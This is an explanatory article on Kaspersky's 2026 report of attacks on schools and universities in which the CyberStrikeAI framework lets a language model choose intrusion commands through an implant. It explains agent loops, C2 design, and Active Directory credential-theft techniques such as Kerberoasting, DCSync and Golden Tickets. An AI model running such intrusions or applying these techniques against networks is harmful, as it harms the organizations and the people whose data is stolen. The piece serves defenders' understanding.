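# Kaspersky's analysis of AI-automated attacks on educational organizations (November 2026)

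## What did Kaspersky report in November 2026?

On 2 November 2026 the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky published an analysis of intrusions at educational organizations in Latin America and Africa that its researchers had observed in September and October. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for penetration testing, the authorized hacking of an organization's systems to find weaknesses. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) credits the analysis to three Kaspersky researchers, Kirill Antonov, Vladislav Vlasov and Dmitry Chizhmak. The full text is on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. Kaspersky also issued a press release, and CNews published the Russian version the same day as *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026).

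A human operator picked the targets and set the goals. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can plan and write computer commands, chose the commands and processed the results on the attackers' server. An implant, a program the attackers had left on the victim's machine, carried out the commands. In the incident Kaspersky reconstructed, the attackers first worked by hand, paused for two weeks and then installed the implant. Within three to four days, they had taken over domain administrator accounts, which control every computer and account in a Windows network. In the final stage, which took less than an hour according to the release in CNews, the attackers moved between computers, collected credentials and exported a database. Nikita Nazarov, who heads Kaspersky's threat exploration team, said in the release that the tool used known techniques, and that AI changes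 how attackers coordinate an intrusion and how fast they carry it out.

A few days before Kaspersky published its analysis, the security company CrowdStrike described a Chinese-linked espionage group that had used AI agents against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) covered both campaigns and found no sign that they were connected, though both divided the work between person and model in the same way. By the end of November the owner of CyberStrikeAI had withdrawn the open-source version, and in early December Microsoft linked the tool to a break-in at an internet provider, as The Hacker News reported in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

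### How an intrusion usually proceeds

An intrusion begins with access to one machine. Attackers may get it with a stolen password, through a flaw in an internet-facing server, or with a phishing email that tricks an employee into opening a malicious file. That machine rarely holds what they want, so they do reconnaissance. They check which account they are using, what it is allowed to do, which other computers exist, and where the valuable data is stored. They usually also take steps to keep their access. For example, they may create a scheduled task, which makes Windows start a program at set times, so that restarting the machine does not lock them out.

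To reach other computers, the attackers need credentials. Windows keeps data in memory that proves who has logged in, so people don't have to retype their password for every shared folder and printer. An attacker with administrator rights on the computer can extract that data. This is called credential dumping, which means extracting passwords, or data that can be used in their place, from a compromised machine. If a technician is also logged in, the attackers may get the technician's credentials, which work on other computers. They then log in to the next machine and repeat the process. This is called lateral movement, and it is hard to notice because each login uses a valid account. Finally, the attackers steal data or, in a ransomware attack, encrypt it.

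A case from June 2026 followed much of this course on a small scale. Jevon Ang and Dray Agha of the security company Huntress described it in The Hacker News' *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (2026). An unknown attacker logged in remotely to a Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in one tool to find shared folders and another to copy files in bulk, then packed up the collected data and sent it to a remote server. Not every intrusion needs every stage, because an attacker whose first account can already read the valuable files has little reason to move on to other machines.

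The Huntress script searched for the domain, a group of Windows computers and accounts that an organization manages through one central directory, Active Directory. The servers that hold the directory, called domain controllers, also check logins. This setup is convenient for a university because students can use one account in any computer room, and a technician can install software on a thousand machines from one desk.

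Someone who steals a domain administrator account can read files on any machine in the domain, reset other people's passwords or push a program to all the computers at once. Changing the stolen password may not keep the thief out, because they may have created more accounts. Attackers created extra accounts at UK schools in September 2026, in a ransomware case that the security company Bitdefender investigated. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, they set up two domain administrator accounts named "library" and "svc_bkpmon", which would not stand out in a school's account list. They then used a domain controller to search for the names and network addresses of other schools.

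### Implants, servers and agents

The attackers work remotely, so they need a channel to the machines they have broken into. The implant is the victim's end of that channel. The command-and-control (C2) server is the attackers' end, which sends commands to implants and collects the results. Traditionally, a person at the server reads those results, decides what to do next and types the next command.

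An AI agent can take over that person's work. It is a language model that uses tools in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can execute commands and run software for its user, as Antoniuk (2026) explains in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*.

Such a loop can leave a recognizable pattern in the timing of commands. At the UK schools, Bitdefender found that the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, and changed a single call 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker gave up on the tool and switched to an older one. Bitdefender judged that nobody could have written the replacement by hand in that time, and concluded that a person had probably chosen the objectives while an agent did the repetitive work. Bitdefender inferred this from the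 timing and style of the commands, since it was observing the victim's side of the channel.

CyberStrikeAI is an attack framework, software that bundles hacking tools with the means to run them. It connects a C2 server to a language model, so the loop runs on the attackers' side and the implant is an ordinary remote-control program that never contacts an AI service.

SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program with a different design that Cisco Talos researchers discovered. The program itself sends questions to four commercial language models and carries out whichever action gets the most votes. A defender could notice an unfamiliar program on an office computer sending requests to four AI companies, a clue that was absent from the attacks Kaspersky analyzed. Cisco Talos could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in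 a real attack, and the copy it found contained placeholders instead of working access keys.

### AI before an attack and AI during it

Nazarov said in the Russian release that, until recently, attackers used AI mostly to prepare attacks. They had it write phishing emails, debug code or look for vulnerabilities. In the attacks on the educational organizations, AI was a core part of the attack and automated actions at several stages. Kaspersky argues that this difference makes its findings important.

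When attackers use a model for preparation, it produces a text or program that a person then uses in the attack, and the model need not receive anything from the victim's network. In live use, the output of each command goes back to the model and influences the next command.

RevengeHotels, a criminal group that steals hotel guests' payment data, used AI to prepare its attacks. Zawya's *Kaspersky warns travellers* gives Kaspersky's account of how the group sent phishing emails to hotel staff in the summer of 2025 and infected their computers with malware. Many of the group's new programs contained code probably generated by AI. Kaspersky did not report that any AI model controlled the malware afterwards.

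The Huntress case is closer to an automated attack. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggested to the researchers that the attacker had gone back and forth with a language model until the script worked. If the attacker was pasting error messages from the victim's server into a chatbot, then a person was doing by hand what an agent does automatically, so the difference between the two is partly one of degree. With a framework like CyberStrikeAI, nobody has to pass results to the model and commands back.

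That matters because a person doing the ferrying has to read each result before deciding on the next step, and can follow only so many victims at once. Ryan Fetterman, who wrote the Cisco Talos report on CLOSEDQUORUM, pointed out that human operators also keep working hours, while an AI system can continue after its operator has stopped watching. He also saw drawbacks for the attackers. Commercial models may refuse requests or return unusable answers, and their providers can limit the number of requests or close the account. These problems, which a human hacker would not face, can stall an attack that depends on such a model.

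The research arm of Check Point, another security company, had already reported in August 2026 that AI was moving from assisting criminals to operating within live attacks, according to THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026). In May, Kaspersky itself had listed "deploying tools" among the ways criminals can use AI, which goes beyond preparation, in a statement in Zawya's *Kaspersky maps Artificial intelligence (AI) and the evolving threat landscape*. Kaspersky's contribution in November was to follow one intrusion from the first manual commands to the export of a database.

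### What the published accounts contain

The Securelist report is the technical account, and the press releases condense it for a general audience. The headline of the Russian release calls the work the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack automated with AI, but whether it is the first depends heavily on what counts as detailed. The release does not date the attacks. The dates given here, September and October 2026, come from two articles based on the company's statement, *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı* on the Turkish site Haberler and Algerie360's *Cyberattaques pilotées par l'IA*. The Turkish article does not include the claim that the analysis is the first. Neither article quotes Nazarov's contrast between preparation and live use.

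Help Net Security's article of 3 November quotes the researchers' technical findings at greater length than the releases do, and is much more specific. For example, it reports that the attackers spent about a day on manual reconnaissance before their two-week pause, and that mapping the domain afterwards took five hours. It also names individual techniques for stealing credentials.

Kaspersky's Russian release was more cautious than Help Net Security's report about who carried out the attack. In the release, Kaspersky mentioned one clue, comments in Chinese in the attackers' scripts, and said such traces do not tie the attack to any known group. It also could not confirm that a single operator controlled all the infrastructure it had found. Help Net Security listed further clues, including server restarts that mostly fell within business hours in the UTC+8 time zone, which includes China,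 and referred to "Chinese-speaking operators". It too reported that Kaspersky had not linked the attack to a known group.

Kaspersky's release and Help Net Security's version also differ in how they describe the AI's role. In the release, Kaspersky described a design in which the operator sets tasks and the model *can* select tools, generate commands and analyze the results on its own. In Help Net Security's version, the model *decides* which commands to run. The release describes only what the software permits. A general description of the tool cannot show that the model chose a particular command in a particular network. That would take evidence from the network or from the attackers' server.

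Kaspersky also has a commercial interest in the subject. The release ends with recommendations that promote the company's own products, starting with its endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records behavior on computers, raises alerts and can block actions. Nazarov may well be right that advanced and properly configured defenses can detect and withstand such attacks, but the example he named was Kaspersky's EDR product.

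The releases do not name the victims or their countries, or give the number of organizations affected. Help Net Security wrote only of "several African and Latin American countries". An "educational organization" might be a large public university or a small private college. Security companies often keep victims' identities confidential, but without names, outsiders cannot compare Kaspersky's account with the victims' own. The releases also do not describe what was in the exported database or whose records the attackers now have.

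## How does CyberStrikeAI let a language model run an intrusion?

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot scan a network or log in to a computer by itself. An attacker who wants a model to run an intrusion needs other software, such as CyberStrikeAI, to turn the model's replies into actions and send the results back to the model.

### The console, the server process and the model

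The operator works in a web browser. Java Companion, in *Exploring CyberStrikeAI*, describes a chat page where the user types a request in ordinary language and the model selects a suitable tool. A dashboard, which appears in Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, shows the state of the platform. The operator doesn't need to remember each tool's command syntax, but still has to know what is worth asking for.

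A single server process, written in the programming language Go, runs behind the web page. It exchanges messages with the model, starts the security tools and keeps track of compromised machines. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, emphasized that one process does all of this. This helps the operator because the results of a scan from outside the network and the output of an implant inside it end up in the same place, so the model can use both when it picks the next step.

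At each step, an agent program of this kind sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and the relevant results so far. It has to resend the history because the model does not remember earlier requests, so the volume of text can become very large. The espionage group that CrowdStrike described used another framework, ARTEX, whose planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments) in one intrusion, or roughly a billion English words. Much of that was presumably the same material sent repeatedly.

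CyberStrikeAI can also add guidance to what the model reads. The project's description, which Team Cymru quotes, mentions predefined "roles" and a system of "skills". In agent software, a role is usually standing instructions that tell the model what kind of specialist to act as, and a skill is a written guide to one type of task. Java Companion also lists a knowledge base, from which the program retrieves passages relevant to the current problem. These features change only the text the model reads, so an operator can adapt the system without retraining the model or having any expertise in machine learning.

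### The security tools and the Model Context Protocol

CyberStrikeAI comes with more than 100 security tools and lets a language model operate them. Most are well-known programs that other people wrote long before CyberStrikeAI and that penetration testers use every day. Java Companion's examples include nmap, which finds computers on a network and the services they offer; hashcat, which recovers scrambled passwords by guessing; and BloodHound, which maps how accounts and permissions in a Windows domain connect.

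CyberStrikeAI does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting language models to other software. A program that offers tools through MCP supplies a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The application that connects to the model includes this list in the text it sends. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The application passes the request to the program that offers the tool, the tool runs, and its output returns to the model as text.

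The standard is general-purpose, and companies use it to connect models to calendars, databases and document archives. It saves developers from writing a separate connection for every pairing of a model and a tool. The specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse any tool call, but each application's developer decides whether to build that in.

According to SourcePulse's *CyberStrikeAI by Ed1s0nZ*, a third-party summary of the project, the framework can use MCP to reach tools on the same machine or across a network, and can connect to collections of tools that someone else runs. Each built-in tool has a short description file that users can edit, and they can add a tool by describing it, without changing the server process. The figure of 100 tools is therefore a starting point, so two attackers with the same version of CyberStrikeAI may have quite different capabilities.

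### Web shells and implants

Tools on the attackers' server can examine a victim's network only from outside. To act inside the network, CyberStrikeAI needs a foothold on one of the victim's machines. This can be either a web shell or an implant.

A web shell is a small script that an attacker plants on a web server, often through a flaw in the site's software. Web servers routinely run scripts, such as one that looks up a timetable and builds the page when a student opens it. The attacker's script works the same way, except that the request contains a command and the returned page contains the command's output. The firewall lets these requests through because a public website has to accept requests from strangers. The method has drawbacks for the attacker. The commands run with the permissions of the web server's account, which may be narrow. The script also remains on the disk, and the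 web server usually logs each request.

With a web shell, the attackers' server contacts the victim's machine. An implant normally contacts the attackers' server instead to fetch tasks, because most networks block unexpected incoming connections to office computers but allow outgoing ones. An implant can also run on machines that host no website. Kaspersky has separate detection names for the Windows and Linux versions of the CyberStrikeAI implant, according to CNews, so one server can control both kinds of machine.

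The model uses both in much the same way, requesting a command on a particular machine and getting text back. Help Net Security's account of the intrusion that Kaspersky reconstructed mentions a compromised database server and an implant, but no web shell, so the attackers may not have needed that feature there.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a technician trying out such a framework on a laboratory computer wants to know whether a 200-gigabyte backup would fit on it. The technician types that question into the console and names the computer. The question is the goal, and it does not specify any command.

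The server process sends the model the question and the list of tools, one of which runs a command on a machine where an implant is active. The model replies with a request to use that tool to run a command that lists the computer's disks and their free space. Nothing has happened on the laboratory computer yet.

The server process reads the request and creates a task for the implant. The next time the implant checks for work, it collects the task, runs the command and sends back the output. The implant has no information about the backup and would have handled any other command the same way.

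The output shows one disk with 60 gigabytes free and an error message for a second disk. The server process adds this output to the history and sends the whole history to the model again. A fixed script might stop here or report that the backup does not fit, but the model can use the error message to choose a different command for reading the second disk. The server creates a task for that command, and the implant returns a result showing 500 gigabytes free on the second disk. The model now has enough information to answer, so it writes a sentence for the technician instead of requesting another tool.

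An intrusion uses the same cycle with harmful goals. The cycle also helps the model recover from mistakes. ITPro reported that one command in the UK school attacks tried to contact the schools' backup software on the wrong port and with the wrong login method. Bitdefender considered this a typical error for a model that writes from memory without consulting the manual. A script with such an error fails, but in a loop the model receives the error message and can try again, though security software may record each failed attempt. The model can also misread a result, and that mistake stays in the history and may mislead it at later steps.

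CyberStrikeAI can run many such loops and divide the work among them. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an investigation by the security company TrendAI, which examined an exposed server from another campaign. The attackers' installation had split the work among 44 agents. It had also written a report on each target, using the same format each time and including an index of evidence. This feature seems to come from legitimate penetration testing, where the client pays for a report. Neither Kaspersky's release nor Help Net Security's article gives the number of agents in the attacks on educational organizations.

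The operator decides how often to step in. In the ARTEX campaign, transcripts CrowdStrike recovered show the operator giving new instructions at decision points. Kaspersky's researchers expect operators to set fewer tasks and supervise the model more as models improve.

### Why the model stays on the attackers' side

Putting a capable language model inside the implant would be impractical because such models take up many gigabytes and run well only on powerful hardware. Even if the download went undetected, the model would noticeably slow down an office computer. A small implant could contact a commercial model over the internet. CLOSEDQUORUM does this instead of contacting a C2 server, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*.

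That design has drawbacks for the attacker besides the unusual traffic. The implant needs keys to the attacker's accounts with the AI services, so an investigator who captures a working copy could find the keys and ask the companies to close the accounts. It also needs instructions for the model, which reveal what the attacker was trying to do. In CyberStrikeAI, the keys and instructions stay on a machine that the victim's investigators normally cannot examine.

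A central model can also combine information from several computers. If one computer's output contains the name of a file server and a second computer has access to that file server, the server process can give the model both facts. An implant that consulted a model separately on each computer would need another way to share its findings.

CyberStrikeAI depends on its C2 server, a weakness that CLOSEDQUORUM avoids. If a hosting company shuts the server down or the victim's firewall blocks it, the implant receives no more commands. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM's command and control as fully autonomous. CLOSEDQUORUM has no comparable server to shut down, but its operator would depend on the AI companies instead.

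The CyberStrikeAI implant is an ordinary remote-control program. Someone who captures it can identify it as part of CyberStrikeAI, but the program alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model or a person wrote a given command. Traffic to the C2 server can also reveal the implant, and Kaspersky's network products detected that traffic.

The attackers can change their plan without modifying the implant. They can switch to a better model, add a tool or pursue a new goal while the same program keeps running on the victim's computer. A person typing commands into a traditional C2 server has the same flexibility, which malware with a fixed routine lacks.

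### Which model did the attackers use?

CyberStrikeAI has no language model of its own. According to SourcePulse's summary, it works with "OpenAI-compatible" models such as GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. These models accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced and many other companies have adopted. Software for running open-weight models, which anyone can download, commonly accepts the same format, so CyberStrikeAI could work with a very wide range of models.

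Neither Kaspersky's release nor Help Net Security's article names the model used in the attacks on educational organizations. Investigators would be unlikely to identify it from the victims' computers, because the implant never contacts a model. Even access to an attackers' server may not be enough. TrendAI had logs and command histories from the exposed server it examined, but the models used there remain unknown, according to The Hacker News. In the ARTEX campaign, CrowdStrike established that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek, but it could not identify a second commercial model.

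Both the release and Help Net Security place the model on the attackers' server. This could mean that the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, or only that software on that server sent requests to a commercial provider. The victim would see no difference, but it matters for stopping the attackers, because a provider can examine its records and close an account, while nobody can withdraw a model already on someone's own machine.

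### Does CyberStrikeAI join two kinds of tool?

Kaspersky's researchers wrote that CyberStrikeAI "completes the kill chain". The kill chain is the security industry's term for the stages of an attack, from first reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. In the researchers' view, HexStrike AI and similar tools cover the "find and break" phase, while Sliver, Mythic and Havoc cover the phase in which attackers establish a foothold and control machines.

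HexStrike AI resembles the outward-facing half of CyberStrikeAI. IT-Online describes it as a layer that lets models such as Claude and GPT run security tools without a person directing each step, and it also uses MCP. Users of underground channels discussed using it against newly discovered flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that handles traffic to companies' internal applications. Such a tool can help an attacker find a way into a machine, but keeping control of the machine usually takes other software.

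Sliver, Mythic and Havoc are open-source command-and-control (C2) frameworks that both penetration testers and criminals use. They produce implants and give the operator a console for sending commands, but they were designed for a person to choose those commands. In *Cross-Platform Rust Loader Delivers Modified Sliver Implant via Cloud Storage Abuse*, Seligman (2026) found attackers using an altered version of Sliver that a separate program downloaded and decrypted on the victim's machine. Sliver managed the machine after the infection, and the attackers had to supply the rest of the operation.

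Other sources support Kaspersky's statement as a description of CyberStrikeAI's features. Java Companion lists a built-in C2 alongside the security tools, and TrendAI found an installation whose workflow ran from reconnaissance and exploitation through C2 to data theft. The project had made a similar claim months before Kaspersky, in a description quoted by CSO Online (2026) in March, which said its tool collection covered "the whole kill chain". The one-sentence description that Team Cymru quoted from around the same time does not mention a C2. The developer may have added the C2 later, or the summary may have left it out.

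The intrusion Kaspersky reconstructed is weaker support because it mainly shows the later stages of an attack. The attackers got in by hand through the database server before they installed the implant, and nothing in Help Net Security's account indicates that they used the framework to find or break into that server. TrendAI's case covers the early stages better. TrendAI found "validation activity", or checks for usable weaknesses, against at least 19 organizations, though these checks do not show that the attackers gained control of all of them.

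Kaspersky's split also makes the two halves look more separate than they were. Metasploit, a penetration testing framework that Java Companion lists among CyberStrikeAI's tools, has long been able to exploit a flaw and then control the machine. Someone could also connect a traditional C2 framework to a model through MCP and get much the same combination from separate parts. CyberStrikeAI offers a ready-made package in which one model can choose the commands in both phases.

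By November 2026, CyberStrikeAI had competitors. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* puts both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX in the category "agentic offensive framework". *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026), published four days before Kaspersky's analysis, reports another C2 framework with built-in AI, which Cisco Talos had already seen in the wild. ARTEX seems to have relied more on other software for the control phase, since the group in CrowdStrike's report installed a separate backdoor, BloodAlchemy, at nine organizations.

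## What happened inside the attacked network?

Based on the published durations, the attackers in the incident Kaspersky reconstructed had taken over domain administrator accounts about 18 or 19 days after they began working manually.

Help Net Security published the most complete set of durations, which the table follows.

| Stage | Duration | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work through the SQL Server | About a day | Collected information about the machine and prepared tools |
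| Pause | Two weeks | No reported activity |
| First actions through the implant | Two minutes | Secured their access and examined the machine |
| Mapping the domain | About five hours | Studied how the domain was organized |
| Interval | A few days | No reported activity |
| Final stage | Less than an hour | Moved to other computers, dumped credentials on several of them and exported a database |

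The takeover of the administrator accounts has no separate row because the published reports give its timing only as three to four days after the implant was installed. It may have happened before or during the final stage.

### The database server

According to CNews, the attackers worked manually through a compromised installation of SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, where they gathered basic information about the machine and prepared their tools. A university might use SQL Server to store and look up data for its enrollment system, payroll or library catalog.

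A database server is a good place to start an intrusion. SQL Server has an optional feature that lets a database administrator run operating system commands, so an intruder who controls the database can also take over the machine. The server also stays on at night, unlike many office computers. If it belongs to the domain, an intruder can usually use it to query Active Directory, the network's central directory, because any ordinary account can read most of the directory's contents. The attackers later mapped the domain, so they presumably had such an account by then.

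Neither Kaspersky's release nor Help Net Security's article explains how anyone first got control of the server. Attackers often guess the password of a database that accepts connections from the internet. They also exploit websites that pass visitors' input to the database unchecked, so that text typed into a search box can act as a database command. Or they may use a password stolen elsewhere. Each case would require a different fix, so this gap limits what other schools can learn from the incident.

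The people who used the server may not have been the ones who broke into it. Help Net Security wrote that the attackers broke in "by hand" through a compromised SQL Server, but the release covers only what they did once they had the server. Some criminals, known as initial access brokers, specialize in breaking into networks and selling the access to others.

An intrusion can also depend on data stolen long before it. In the ARTEX campaign, the operator attacking a Greek government body gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory. The copy contained authentication keys that the organization had probably not changed since, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes. If the attackers at the educational organization had similar material, their attack began long before the day of manual work.

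### The two-week pause

The attackers stopped their activity after about a day, and neither the release nor Help Net Security explains why. They may have been busy with other victims, or waiting to see whether anyone had noticed them, since an administrator who finds an intruder's tools on a server will probably remove them within two weeks. A broker may have been looking for someone to buy access to the network, which would also explain why the activity resumed with a different tool. Alternatively, the same attackers may have needed the time to set up CyberStrikeAI.

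The two-week pause refers only to activity in the victim's network. The attackers could have spent that time studying what they had collected, which would leave no trace there.

### From the implant to the export

The attackers then installed the CyberStrikeAI implant. Within two minutes, they had set up persistence, a way to keep their access, and gathered information about the machine. Algerie360 mentions malicious scheduled tasks among the behavior Kaspersky detected in the attacks, so the attackers may well have used one for persistence here.

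The attacker then spent about five hours mapping the domain. This means finding out which accounts are administrators, which groups they belong to, which computers they can control and which accounts run services such as databases. Much of this information is in the directory, where an attacker can read it without bypassing any protections. The map shows which ordinary account could lead to a more powerful one. For instance, a technician might have administrator rights on 40 computers in a library, and a domain administrator might regularly log in to one of them.

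Five hours is a long time to spend reading a directory, since a program can copy a small domain's directory in minutes. The domain may have been large, or the attackers may have spread out their queries to attract less attention. They may also have started acting on what they found before they finished mapping the domain.

Kaspersky's release and Help Net Security's article don't describe the next few days. The final stage then took less than an hour. That is enough time if the attackers already know which computers to target and have working credentials for them, because logging in to another computer takes seconds. Preparation may therefore explain much of the speed, and who or what chose each step is a separate question.

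### How Kerberos works

Kaspersky's researchers named five techniques used after a machine is compromised: Kerberoasting, AS-REP roasting, dumping the memory of the LSASS process, DCSync and the Golden Ticket. Four of them are easier to understand with some knowledge of Kerberos, the main system that computers in a Windows domain use to check who someone is.

Kerberos lets people use many servers without sending their password to each one. When a lecturer logs in to an office computer, the computer proves to a domain controller that the lecturer knows the password, and the domain controller replies with a ticket-granting ticket (TGT), which works like a day pass. CrowdStrike describes the part of the system that issues TGTs as the Key Distribution Center, which runs on the domain controllers in a Windows domain.

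When the lecturer later opens a folder on a file server, the office computer sends the TGT to the domain controller and requests a second ticket, called a service ticket, that is valid only for that server. The file server checks this ticket and determines whether the lecturer may open the folder. The lecturer doesn't have to retype the password.

Encryption protects the tickets from forgery. The domain controller encrypts each service ticket with a key that belongs to the account running the service, so the file server can read its own tickets and the lecturer cannot alter them. It encrypts every TGT with the key of a special account, KRBTGT, which nobody uses to log in. Windows derives these keys from the accounts' passwords and stores them along with other scrambled forms of the passwords, known as hashes. An attacker can sometimes use a stolen hash or key directly, without working out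 the password.

### The five techniques

**Kerberoasting** works because any user in a domain can request a ticket for almost any service, even one they have no permission to use. The domain controller encrypts part of that ticket with a key made from the service account's password, so an attacker can copy the ticket and try passwords until one decrypts it. The attacker then has the service account's password, and administrators often give such accounts more rights than they need.

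**AS-REP roasting** works on accounts that don't require a computer to prove it knows the password before the domain controller sends a reply encrypted with the user's key. This check is normally on, but is sometimes turned off to support old software. Without it, anyone can request the reply and use it to guess the password, and a correct guess gives the attacker the account.

**Dumping the memory of LSASS**, the Windows process that handles logins and holds users' credentials, is a form of credential dumping. The copied memory can include password hashes and Kerberos tickets for everyone who is logged in, sometimes including a domain administrator who logged in for a routine task.

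**DCSync** abuses the process domain controllers use to keep their copies of the directory identical. An attacker using an account with permission to request this copying can pose as another domain controller and get a real one to send the password hashes of any account, including KRBTGT, without running a program on it.

A **Golden Ticket** is a forged TGT. Domain controllers trust a TGT because it is encrypted with the KRBTGT key, so an attacker who has stolen that key can forge tickets for any user, with any group memberships and a lifetime of years. The forged tickets keep working even after an administrator whose account was stolen changes their password.

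The two roasting techniques suit an attacker with only an ordinary account. The attacker guesses passwords on their own hardware, so wrong guesses don't lock the victim's account or show up as failed logins. CyberStrikeAI's tools include hashcat, which does this kind of guessing. It may find a password made of a word and a year in seconds, but it may never find a long random one.

This guessing could explain some of the silent days before the final stage. The attackers could have collected tickets while mapping the domain, spent a few days guessing passwords elsewhere and returned when one worked. However, neither the release nor Help Net Security mentions a guessed password.

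Attackers use DCSync and Golden Tickets later in an intrusion. CrowdStrike notes that an attacker must already have domain administrator privileges to extract the KRBTGT hash needed for a Golden Ticket. The ticket is therefore mainly a way to keep control of a domain. By default, domain administrators also have the right to request the copying that DCSync abuses, but organizations sometimes give that right to other accounts, such as one that synchronizes the directory with a cloud service.

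None of the five techniques is new or specific to AI. *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* is a public guide to such attacks and the defenses against them, published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cybersecurity center. Many organizations remain exposed because the techniques mostly use ordinary features of Windows. A university, for example, can't stop its computers from requesting service tickets without stopping people from using the services.

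Kaspersky's researchers listed the five actions while explaining what familiarly happens on a compromised machine, so the list should not be read as a step-by-step record of this incident. Help Net Security's article gives no time, account or result for any of them. The release in CNews names none of them and refers more generally to extracting credentials. The Turkish article *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı* describes the credential dumping that Kaspersky detected as taking credentials from processes in memory, which matches an LSASS dump. The published accounts do not show whether the other actions succeeded in this network.

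### Did the final hour come before or after the takeover?

The final hour could fit into the three to four days in two ways. The attackers may have taken over the administrator accounts during that hour, at the end of the period, or they may have taken over the accounts first and then used them to move around the network and export the database.

Help Net Security's wording slightly favors the first reading. Help Net Security describes the final hour, then adds that "the whole thing" took three to four days from the agent's deployment to the compromise of the domain administrator accounts. The release in CNews reverses the order, giving the takeover first and then the "final stage of the attack". This could easily be read as a sequence of events, but it could also be two separate measurements of the same few days.

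The techniques don't show when the takeover happened either. Attackers often dump credentials on several machines because they are still looking for an administrator's, which would put the takeover inside the final hour. But they also do it after they have an administrator account, to collect more credentials in case they lose that one. If the attackers used DCSync or a Golden Ticket during the final hour, they probably had domain administrator rights by then, but they could have gained those rights half an hour earlier.

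The order therefore remains uncertain. It hardly affects the attack's overall length, because Help Net Security places the final hour a few days after the mapping, at roughly the same time as the takeover. It matters more for how the attackers reached the database. On the second reading, they already controlled every machine in the domain when the final hour began, so hardly anything in the domain could have kept them out. The first reading would make the hacking more impressive, because they would have started with narrower access and gained full control in under an hour.

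If the final hour is part of the three to four days, the published accounts describe about six hours of activity out of 72 to 96. The implant may have been idle for the rest, or it may have taken actions that Kaspersky did not see or that the shorter accounts left out. "Three to four days" is therefore elapsed time, and the implant may have been active for much less of it.

### The exported database

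Neither the release nor Help Net Security's article describes the contents of the database. An educational organization's databases may hold anything from grades, health information, staff salaries or research results to room bookings, so the harm to the people concerned could range from serious to almost none. The number of databases is also slightly unclear, as CNews and Help Net Security refer to one and Algerie360 refers to several.

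It is also unclear where the exported database was. The attackers had been working through a SQL Server from the first day and could probably have copied data from it without taking over the domain. But they exported a database only at the end, after moving to other computers. This suggests that the database they wanted was on a different server, or that they lacked the rights to read it at first. They could also have left the export until last because it was the most conspicuous step.

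Exporting a database copies its contents into a file, which the attackers would still have to transfer out of the network. They probably did, because Nikita Nazarov of Kaspersky listed removing data among the framework's procedures. But he was describing the attacks in general and did not mention this database.

It is unknown what the attackers did with the data. The press accounts mention no ransom demand, no encrypted computers and no sale or publication of the data. Spies often steal data quietly and keep it, but criminals may also wait months before they sell it or threaten to publish it. The accounts also don't explain whether the intrusion ended because the organization removed the attackers or because they left with what they wanted.

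### How typical was this incident?

The durations in the table come from a single case, which Kaspersky describes as "one of the incidents" its researchers reconstructed. The release gives no comparable figures for the other victims, and the attackers may have moved much faster or slower in those networks.

Algerie360 reports that only some of the attacks compromised administrator accounts. CNews mentions suspicious queries about the structure of the attacked organizations' domains, so the attackers seem to have tried to map more than one network. Algerie360 also lists both a Windows and a Linux implant used in the attacks, which suggests that some of the compromised machines ran Linux, but it doesn't say which victims those machines belonged to.

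Researchers have good reason to reconstruct the most complete case. An attack that runs from the first server to a stolen database shows every stage, which makes the report more useful to defenders. But choosing such a case can also make the attackers look more successful than they usually were.

The ARTEX campaign shows how large that difference can be. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of only nine of the more than 200 targets, and saw the group try common passwords on many accounts at 12 or more others. The real number of break-ins may be higher, since CrowdStrike counted only those it could confirm. Kaspersky's release gives no such breakdown for the educational organizations, so anywhere from a small minority to most of the attacks could have ended with control of the domain.

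## What did the AI contribute, and did it make the attack faster?

In the incident Kaspersky reconstructed, a person did the first day's work. A language model probably chose most of the commands after the attackers installed the implant, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The attack as a whole wasn't fast by the standards of human intruders, so the model's main contribution may have been to save the operator work.

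### Who did what

The table separates what the person did from what the model did. "Documented" marks points Kaspersky reported about this incident, and "Inferred" marks points that follow from the timing or from how CyberStrikeAI works.

| Part of the attack | Who or what did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim and the goal | Operator | Inferred, since the tool needs someone to set a goal |
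| Break-in and first day on the SQL Server | A person, by hand | Documented, though it may have been more than one person |
| Installing the implant | Probably a person | Inferred |
| Securing access and examining the machine | Model or a fixed script | Inferred |
| Mapping the domain | Probably the model | Inferred; the amount of supervision is unknown |
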